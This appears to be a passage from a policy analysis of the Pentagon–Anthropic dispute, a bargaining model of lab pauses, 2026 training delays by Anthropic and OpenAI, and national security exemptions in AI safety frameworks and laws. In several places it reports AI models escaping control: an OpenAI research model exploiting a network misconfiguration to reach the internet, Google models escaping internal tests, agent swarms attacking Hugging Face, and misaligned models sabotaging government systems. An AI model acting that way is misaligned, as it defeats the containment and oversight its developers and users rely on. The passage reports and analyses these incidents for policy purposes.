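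Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon, which relied on Claude most and allowed itself six months to replace it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the ban, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on March 2, three days after the president's order, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies could move quickly because an interruption to their work mattered less, or because officials had not yet worked out how much it mattered.

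### Agencies that came back for Mythos

The government became interested in Anthropic again within weeks. Before the company announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it briefed officials at several agencies on the model. It later gave government partners access and put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

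According to news reports that Lin cites from around the same time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services around the end of February. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, so the department was removing Claude while one of its own agencies was adopting an Anthropic model.

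Lin's March order had lifted the government-wide ban by then, which made it easier for agencies to try Mythos. The order did not require them to, so those that did presumably wanted it. Lin thought their interest undercut the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own products. It also suggests that a government can depend on a lab's next model as well as the one it already uses. The Pentagon could replace Claude because rivals had roughly similar models, but it could not replace Mythos if no other lab had a model as good at finding software flaws.

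That gives a lab with a clear technical lead some protection when it holds back a release. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but offered it to government agencies, so officials who had recently denounced the company had a reason to cooperate with it. This case doesn't show whether a lab would have the same protection if it withheld a model from the government too.

### A simple bargaining model

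A small model helps to explain why dependence can either protect a lab or expose it to pressure. Suppose that *B* is the harm the lab expects to avoid by pausing, *C* is what it expects to lose to competitors, *F* is the size of the government's penalty and *p* is the chance that the government imposes it. The lab pauses if

*B* > *C* + *pF*

If a lab pauses development, the government can tolerate the pause and accept any harm to its work. It can also exclude the lab and take on the burden of switching to another supplier, or compel the lab and accept the legal and political consequences. If it picks the option with the smallest downside, exclusion is a believable threat when switching is a small burden, and compulsion becomes more attractive when switching is a large one.

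The numbers in this table are invented and are in millions of dollars. In each case *B* is 900 and *C* is 400, so the lab pauses if the expected penalty is below 500.

| Situation | Cost to tolerate | Cost to exclude | Cost to compel | Government's cheapest choice | Lab's expected cost of pausing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, weak power to compel | 300 | 800 | 600 | Tolerate | 400 + 10% × 1,000 = 500 | The lab pauses |
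| One supplier, strong power to compel | 300 | 800 | 200 | Compel | Depends on the order | An order ends the pause |
| Several suppliers, broad penalty | 150 | 100 | 600 | Exclude | 400 + 70% × 1,000 = 1,100 | The lab does not pause |
| Several suppliers, loss of the contract only | 150 | 100 | 600 | Exclude | 400 + 70% × 100 = 470 | The lab pauses |

In the first case, the government depends heavily on the lab but cannot easily do anything about the pause. The chance of a penalty is still 10%, because officials may misjudge their position or act in anger. In the second case, the government can force the lab to continue, which removes the benefit of pausing, whereas a penalty adds to the downsides.

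When there are several suppliers, the government has less reason to punish the lab because others can fill the gap, but punishing it also does the government less harm. In the third and fourth cases, excluding the lab is only slightly better for the government than tolerating the pause, and a government that did not care about setting an example might well allow the pause.

The dependence argument assumes that the more a government needs a lab, the less able the lab is to pause. In the model, that is true only if the government can easily compel the lab. Under US law, the government has a stronger case for forcing a lab to keep providing an existing model than for forcing it to build a new one. A lab that the military cannot replace therefore runs a greater risk of compulsion if it withdraws a model than if it halts training.

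Hegseth's threats in February fit the model only partly. He told Amodei that the department had plenty of other vendors, which implies that it could easily replace Claude and makes his threat to exclude the company believable. He also threatened to compel the company, which makes sense only if the department needed Claude and could not easily replace it. Perhaps he was unsure how long a replacement would take, or wanted to use every threat available.

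Claude was still hard to replace when the government chose to exclude Anthropic. The government made the switch easier by spreading it over six months, so it could keep using Claude while it looked for an alternative. Trump's warning about criminal consequences put pressure on Anthropic to cooperate, though Amodei had already offered to help with the move. His offer protected soldiers who were using Claude, but it also made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic. A lab that promises a smooth handover should expect to lose some bargaining power.

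The government may also have valued the effect on other labs. If Lin was right that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic, it was willing to accept a greater loss than the dispute alone justified. In the model, valuing this deterrent effect lowers the government's net loss from excluding a lab and makes a penalty more likely, even against a lab that is hard to replace.

### How much money was at stake

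The contract was too small to explain much. Its ceiling was $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is roughly 0.7% of the $14 billion in annual revenue Anthropic had in February.

The wider ban was far more expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the department, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be about 14% of the February figure and 20 times the yearly value of the contract. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the ban. One partner had already replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

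Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, and the government cited reports that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because her order had blocked the measures by then. The estimate is probably better evidence of what Anthropic feared in March than of what a ban would have cost.

These two sums correspond to the last two rows of the model. With the invented figures, a 70% chance of a penalty stops the lab from pausing only if the penalty is above about $714 million. Losing the contract would cost the lab far less than that, but a ban that drives away commercial customers could cost it more. So the government's power over a lab depends less on how much it buys than on how many other customers it can drive away.

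The courts have limited that power somewhat. During Lin's case, the Justice Department conceded that the first designation would not stop defense contractors from using Claude in their other work. It would not even stop them from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin then rejected the broader ban altogether. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld still covers subcontractors, so Anthropic loses more than its own contract.

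Anthropic refused even though the threat was already explicit. It told Lin's court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That suggests *B* can be large enough to outweigh a likely and expensive penalty, at least for this company and this issue. Anthropic might value a safety pause less than those limits, or more if it feared a catastrophe. By refusing two military uses, it gave up some government business but could keep improving Claude for everyone else, whereas a long training halt would put all its revenue at risk. That competitive loss could easily be larger than anything the Pentagon imposed.

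The government would also face a different choice if a lab halted training. Anthropic's limits immediately restricted what the military could do with Claude, whereas a halt would not affect any current use for months. Officials might still punish the lab as a warning to others, but they would give up a working model by doing so.

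## Government objections to slowing down, and the delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, while officials in Washington argued against slowing down. Most of the officials' arguments concern China, the proper role of private companies or the labs' motives, and would apply even if the military had never bought a model. Only the argument that the armed forces need the newest model depends directly on the military's reliance on AI labs. Officials who oppose a slowdown are therefore not necessarily trying to protect a military supplier.

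### The race with China

In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The worry is that China will get the military benefits of AI first if American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that voluntary pauses cannot change governments' pursuit of dominance.

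Defense officials opposed a pause before they depended on any frontier lab. In May 2023, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, said he knew that some people "have advocated for taking a knee for six months" and answered "No" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). The labs' models did not reach classified networks until the following year. The Pentagon gave the same answer before and after it came to rely on the labs, so its answer today is weak evidence about the effect of that reliance.

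Amodei also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, but for a different reason. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra time. He believes researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

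Calling most pauses "disarmament" is misleading, because a lab that halts training keeps its existing models running. A halt is more like postponing the next generation of a weapon, and how much that matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead.

Amodei wrote in a November essay, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay set the whole American frontier back by six weeks, it would use up about 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a twelve-month one. A delay at one lab would use up less, because its American rivals are usually only a few months behind and would keep going. The China objection is therefore weak against short delays. It is strong against long delays that China does not join, because a year or two of delay by every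 American lab would probably use up the whole lead.

Amodei and Lifland give the two main replies to the stronger version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep export controls and supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown would be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

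President Trump has rejected a slowdown, but his administration has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down, but it suggests that officials think some cooperation is possible despite the rivalry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, so a government that pushed its labs to race could provoke an attack on those labs.

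### What the military needs, and who decides

The argument that the military needs the newest model is strongest for Mythos. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Mythos. The officials were also testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. This is a good argument against withdrawing Mythos but a weaker one against delaying the next model, because the agency could keep using Mythos in the meantime.

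The military is also coming to rely on AI more generally. Michael said the number of users rose from 80,000 in December 2025, when the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, to 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). Graham's September figure was more than 2 million in a single week. But the platform now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so this growth makes the military more dependent on AI labs as a group without making any one of them indispensable.

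The best reply is that a new model is useful to the military only if the military can trust it. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents similar to those that had attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is even partly right, a military that rushed to install such a model could make itself more vulnerable.

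Michael is skeptical of such fears. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he referred at a defense conference on September 10 to a viral post by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer who had warned that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Michael called this kind of thinking a "doom loop" and said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

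In June, though, Michael had called the weaponization of models concerning and said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard them (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Labs cannot always finish safeguards by a model's planned release date, so an official who wants those safeguards should accept some delayed releases.

Michael also objects to companies limiting what the military does. He told the September conference that the department needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's terms as an infringement on the military's authority. This is a reasonable objection to a supplier's limits on use but a weak one against a training halt, because a lab that declines to build its next model leaves every military decision to the military. The objection would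 be stronger if the lab used the delay as leverage, for example by withholding a model until officials changed a policy.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts private control, but worries about companies moving too fast. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and objects to giving Amodei so much power over the pace. If companies should not set the pace alone, that applies to speeding up as well as slowing down, and a public body would need the power to order a pause.

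### The charge that slowing down helps the leaders

After Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The Patriot Post carried a similar accusation, that labs want to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026).

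Sacks is right that a single lab generally needs no permission to stop training. But competitors that agree with each other to limit their work could break antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

Sacks's question counts against the dependence argument because it implies that labs are free to slow down on their own. He may have meant it only as a debating point, and he did not speak for the Pentagon. Still, the administration would find it harder to punish a lab for halting unilaterally after one of its own advisers had asked what was stopping labs from slowing down.

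There are grounds to suspect Anthropic's motives. Karpf points out that the company was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that froze the current ranking would benefit it. But a lab that delays alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei's legislative proposals also include terms that a company seeking protection would probably avoid. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with a new AI law should not shield companies from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules.

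### What the labs delayed

The table lists the main delays that Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves.

| Began in 2026 | Lab | What it delayed | Kind of pause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos Preview | Release hold | Open-ended |
| Summer | OpenAI | One stage of training on its latest models | Training halt | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
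| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training halt | 11 days |
| By November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Release hold | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Training halt | At least six weeks |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | None of the three | 14 days per model |

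The Mythos hold did little harm to the government because agencies could get access, and they may even have benefited from the hold. A lab has limited computing power, so new customers can compete with existing ones for it, and wider access to a model that finds software flaws also helps attackers. An agency that already has such a model therefore has a reason to prefer that the lab keep it from others.

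Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for its model weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Officials worried about China have a reason to welcome the added security, since a spy who stole the weights could wipe out much of the American lead at once.

The release hold is a separate decision. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the *general* release of new frontier models, which could still allow selected customers to get them. The company also delayed full internal use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

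The six-week training delay probably changes the overall pace of AI very little. Lifland reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that it delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. If the estimate also held for the American lead over China, the delay would use up less than 2% of a six-month lead.

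The 14-day wait could matter more than it seems because it applies to every new frontier model. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for maintaining such a wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
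|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed legal minimum | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain, and they generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The restriction covers only the lab's own capabilities research, so the lab could deliver a new model to the Pentagon on the first day of the wait. The pause that does more to slow dangerous AI could therefore disadvantage the military less in the short run.

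Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the time on later stages. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, but Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include METR staff and have access similar to that of employees, are better placed to check.

### Why Anthropic's delay is a weak test

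By November, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude, so Anthropic's delay does not show what happens when a lab that the Pentagon relies on halts training. Anthropic had also already suffered the penalty a supplier would fear, exclusion by the government. In the bargaining model, threatening to exclude a lab does little to deter it from pausing if it has already been excluded.

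Part of the defense establishment still relied on Anthropic despite the ban. The NSA kept using Mythos. In mid-July, the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1, but within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now. The defense users may have had an interest in Anthropic's next model, but a six-week delay to that model, which Anthropic had not begun to train, would not interrupt the NSA's work, because the agency already had Mythos.

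A new dispute with the government could also have damaged Anthropic's improved relations outside the Pentagon. In September, Michael said he was glad that the company had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed the earlier dispute as a "kerfuffle". Anthropic delayed training anyway, which is weak evidence that it did not expect a six-week halt to cause a new dispute.

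The objections quoted above are to slowing down as a general policy or to Amodei's legislative proposals. None is a complaint by a defense or intelligence agency about a particular delay. That fits the view that agencies can tolerate short delays, but officials may have complained in private.

### Labs that the Pentagon still uses

OpenAI's September halt is a better test. On September 20, an internal research model exploited a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network to get limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account. The model reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI also suspended tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on October 1. This was its second halt in a few months. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training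 a second time* (2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

Ten days before the escape, Michael said that the Pentagon would finish moving its classified work off Claude by the end of the month, and ChatGPT was one of the replacements. OpenAI stopped training its best models just as the military was coming to depend on it more, which shows that defense work does not make every training halt impossible.

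But the halt was short and followed a security failure. The Pentagon plans to run OpenAI's models on classified networks, so it has reason to want the company to find out how one escaped. The halt also did not require the Pentagon to give up any model it already had. The case is much weaker evidence of how officials would respond if a lab stopped for a year because of a danger they did not believe in.

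OpenAI has since made it easier to interrupt its own research. Its "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and for frontier research, output also stops if the Control Room fails. These controls cover OpenAI's research systems, so OpenAI could not use them to switch off a model that a contractor hosts for the military.

There is less evidence about the Pentagon's other suppliers. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and Johnson includes Google among the companies whose models escaped internal tests over the summer, so Google has faced a similar reason to stop. Musk, whose company supplies Grok, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in November and proposed evolving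 limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. These statements suggest that suppliers feel free to support a slowdown in public, but doing so is much easier than carrying one out.

### Delays that come from the government

The government can also slow AI down, for instance through the June 2026 executive order on early government access. If a lab that volunteers would otherwise have given its other trusted partners access immediately, taking part delays release to everyone except the government by up to 30 days. The delay would be shorter if the lab ran its own tests during the same period.

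That month, the government also caused a much more abrupt delay with its export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers lost access for 19 days, longer than OpenAI's September halt. The officials behind the order evidently thought some security risks justified taking a leading American model out of service, despite the race with China.

Michael has since threatened labs with export controls if they do not cooperate with the government. He is on the president's task force on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. A senior official at the Pentagon, one of the labs' largest potential customers, therefore helps oversee them. Export controls could punish a lab for pausing by cutting it off from foreign customers, but they could not make it train a new model.

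Many lab employees want the government to help them slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate halt. Researchers' support for slowing down would also make a forced training run harder to carry out.

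Amodei goes further in his November essay. He wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or its training and use inside a lab, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. The other parts of his plan are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period for AI research. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted.

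Amodei also wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Anthropic had good reason to ask for one after June's abrupt export control order. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable, because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor. He would rather limit the computing power that labs can use for AI research, because it is easier to measure than risk.

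A legal power to order pauses would address several of the objections. A public body would make the decision, every American lab could face the same rule, and a lab would not have to choose between safety and its market position. But the government would still have a conflict of interest, because it would be deciding whether to delay models that its own military wanted. Officials might approve a risky model because they needed it, or block its public release while keeping it for their own use.

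Congress may also take a long time to create such a power. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has said AI regulation would be a top priority for the new majority that takes over in January. Until a law passes, a lab that wants to halt training for a long time will have to do so on its own authority.

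## National security exemptions in safety frameworks and AI laws

If Congress gives a public body the power to order pauses, Congress will have to decide whether that power covers models the military wants. An exemption would let a lab legally keep training or supplying such a model despite a pause order. How much the exemption weakened that power would depend on who could invoke it, what findings they had to make first, which models it covered, how long it lasted and who reviewed it.

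An exemption permits development but doesn't require it, so it is weaker than an order under the Defense Production Act. But it would weaken the protection a lab gets from a published rule, because officials could ask why the lab had not used the exemption.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exempts government work from its safety framework. However, the European Union's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and California's AI law does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

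### Anthropic's emergency clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had an exemption for emergencies, but not for defense customers. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions. Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened. AI also had to be useful in that intervention. Anthropic promised to consult governmental authorities first and to make its case publicly as far as possible.

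Ordinary competition with China would not have met that standard, nor would the Pentagon's wish for a better model. But the clause gave the bad actor only as an example, so Anthropic could have recognized other emergencies. Government officials could not trigger the clause or veto its use, and it had no time limit. Anthropic's board would probably have had to agree to its use, because the clause appeared among the rules for amending the policy, and amendments required the board's approval.

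The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted that the policy had little else about communicating with governments. Its paper *Responsible Scaling* recommended that Anthropic specify when it would alert authorities to the risks it found. The policy provided for working with national security authorities on the most serious cases of misuse, but it included no general duty to warn them about a dangerous model.

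Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep serving existing customers without an exemption. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to give its partners "continued access to their present tier of models" during one. If it found a deployed model to be more dangerous than tests had shown, it would stop supplying new customers. In a safety emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to continue serving existing ones. A military customer could therefore have kept its current model through a training halt, and an exemption would have mattered mainly for the next model.

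Anthropic also said in 2023 that the dangers of other companies' models did not justify dangerous models of its own. A year later it replaced the emergency clause with the much broader competitor condition. Version 3 of the policy has no emergency clause, and such a clause would have less to override now that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

### Special terms for government customers

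Anthropic makes exceptions for governments in its rules on how customers may use Claude. The standard rules would prohibit much of what a military does, including weapons design, targeting and battlefield management. The *Usage Policy* lets Anthropic write different terms for "certain governmental customers" if it judges, without outside review, that the contract's limits and the safeguards are adequate. The exception changes what a customer may do with a model, but not Anthropic's duties to test and secure it.

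Some customers can also get weaker filters. In version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic counts "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Both government and private laboratories could qualify. When Anthropic planned this system in 2024, it intended to vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its work, and to treat that vetting as a substitute for the filter.

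Anthropic warns in version 3.4 that the danger of a misaligned model committing sabotage may eventually extend to systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings", which is a reason for more caution with government customers.

The policy may still have a gap. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports on its publicly deployed models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks. A model supplied only to intelligence agencies, such as Claude Gov, does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic can include such a model voluntarily, and much of the analysis of a closely related public model would also apply to it. But a government-only model far more capable than the public ones might go without a published assessment even if no one invoked an exemption.

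OpenAI's rule on training leaves less room to exempt a favored customer. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, it must halt further development, whoever the buyer is. The rule may change, because OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

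OpenAI also has separate principles for national security work. Under these, it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law. It accepts that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings, but thinks it should not deploy powerful AI where no appropriate body can oversee its use. The principles do not cover pauses.

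When OpenAI explained its classified agreement with the Pentagon, it wrote that it had at first stayed out of such work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it was still unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security tasks. By its own account, waiting for safety reasons did not stop it from getting the contract later. But OpenAI was not yet a supplier on classified networks, so the wait did not take away anything the military was already using.

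### What a redacted report can hide

Anthropic may redact its public Risk Reports to comply with national security restrictions or its contracts. A redaction can prevent outsiders from learning that a safeguard is missing, although it does not itself remove any safeguard.

Anthropic has some protections against abuse of this power. It has added a promise, since version 3.0, to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers "highly capable" models and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report omits that much. The trust can also request an outside review at any time.

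However, the reviewer may not see everything either. Anthropic can withhold material that the law prohibits sharing, which presumably includes classified information if the reviewer lacks clearance. Reviewers must also keep national security matters confidential when they publish their findings, though they could still report that they disagreed with the company and whether a redaction was material to the disagreement. For a model used in classified work, such a report might be the only public sign of a problem.

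### Exemptions in AI laws and bills

The European Union has the broadest exclusion. Article 2(3) of its AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. No official has to invoke the exclusion or find that an emergency exists, and it never expires. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, points out that a European lab in a dispute like Anthropic's would have no regulator to turn to and could rely only on its contract.

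The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a lab that sells a general-purpose model to businesses cannot escape the Act by also selling it to an army. The Act's heaviest duties for frontier labs apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It could do so for the commercial version but not for a purely military one. A model built only for a defense ministry would probably avoid the Act entirely, even if it were easy to steal.

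California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, has no general defense exemption, but two of its provisions come close to one. One is its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A lab therefore does not have to assess the danger of a lawful military cyber operation that uses its model, but it would still have to assess the risk of that model escaping from the lab's data center.

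The other provision matters more for pauses. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. The law does not order labs to pause, but it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a lab's framework required it to delay a dangerous model but its Pentagon contract required delivery by a fixed date, California probably could not enforce the delay. The lab and the agency would have created this exemption by signing the contract, without any finding by the president.

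A lab could get a similar result by rewriting its framework to exempt government work. Under SB 53, it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's law and the EU's, applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and to some internal models that could get around human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act has no general defense exemption either. The version the legislature first passed would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and modeled the law on California's. Like California's law, it is now mainly about transparency and includes no duty to pause from which a lab could be exempted.

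AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not need an exemption to depart from it. The six companies involved agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), but neither commitment requires them to pause development.

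Exemptions would matter much more under the three proposals in Congress, because each would let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the main terms of all three, and none of those terms is a defense waiver. None of the proposals is law yet, so Congress could still add one.

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A defense waiver would therefore matter only for the power to block a model.
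- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. If delivery to the military did not count as a release, the Pentagon could get the model without a waiver.
- The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A waiver here could override a training halt directly.

Amodei's legislative outline from June does not exempt military models. It would limit the power to block a model to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would add protections against political favoritism. Those protections should also apply to exemptions, because an official could greatly benefit one lab by excusing it from a rule that binds its rivals.

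### A precedent from air pollution law

The Clean Air Act shows how a president can use a national security exemption that looks narrow. Section 112 limits toxic emissions from industrial plants, but paragraph (i)(4) lets the president exempt a plant for up to two years after finding that the technology to meet the standard is not available and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. The president can renew the exemption for up to two years at a time, and must report each exemption to Congress.

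No president had used this power before 2025. In March of that year, the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to request exemptions by email. On April 8, President Trump exempted a group of coal power plants from a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants. The Associated Press counted 47 exempted companies with at least 66 plants. The exemption runs from the rule's deadline in July 2027 to July 2029. Trump later exempted chemical manufacturers, facilities that sterilize medical equipment, iron ore processors and others. By the end of 2025, he had exempted well over 150 facilities.

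The required findings did little to limit the number of exemptions. Each proclamation made a single set of findings covering all the plants on its list. The agency had estimated in 2024 that most coal power capacity already met the new limit on particle emissions, so it is hard to believe that the technology was unavailable. Environmental groups sued, but the Act does not require any independent body to approve an exemption before it takes effect.

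Copying this test into an AI law would be a serious mistake. The Clean Air Act treats a lack of adequate technology as a reason to let a plant keep running, whereas a lack of adequate safeguards is the reason a safety framework requires a pause. A president could therefore exempt a lab in exactly the cases the duty to pause was written for. Two years is also a long time in AI. If a lab released a new model every four months, one exemption could cover six.

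| Exemption | Who invokes it | Required finding | Time limit | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause | Anthropic | An extreme emergency | None | Consultation with government, and a public case where possible |
| Anthropic's terms for government customers | Anthropic, in a contract | Limits and safeguards are adequate | The length of the contract | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Nobody; it is automatic | None; the purpose must be exclusively military, defense or national security | None | None in advance |
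| California's SB 53, federal contracts | The lab and a federal agency, by signing a contract | None, but the conflict must be strict | The length of the contract | A court, if the state sues |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | The president | No available technology, and a national security interest | Two years, renewable | A report to Congress |

### Which risks a closed network reduces

Supporters of an exemption can reasonably argue that a classified network is safer than the open internet. Whether that justifies lifting a pause depends on why the lab paused. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic decided when it could release a model based on the risks of people using it, and when it could train one based on the risks of "merely possessing" it.

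| Risk | What a closed government network changes |
|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists misuse a released model | Reduces the risk greatly, because only vetted staff have access |
| Government staff misuse the model | Little; the lab may be less able to detect it |
| Thieves steal the weights | May protect the government's copy well, but leaves the lab's copy as exposed as before |
| A misaligned model causes harm during training | Nothing, because the model is still at the lab |
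| A misaligned model causes harm in government use | Makes escape harder, but may give the model sensitive data and hide its behavior from the lab |

The case for an exemption is strongest when a lab is withholding a model from release because people could misuse it. If the concern is that criminals could use the model to attack hospitals, the lab can give it to a military cyber defense team without creating much of that risk. The lab may not need an exemption to do so. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed limited access for vetted users if the company could grant it safely, and Anthropic later gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview.

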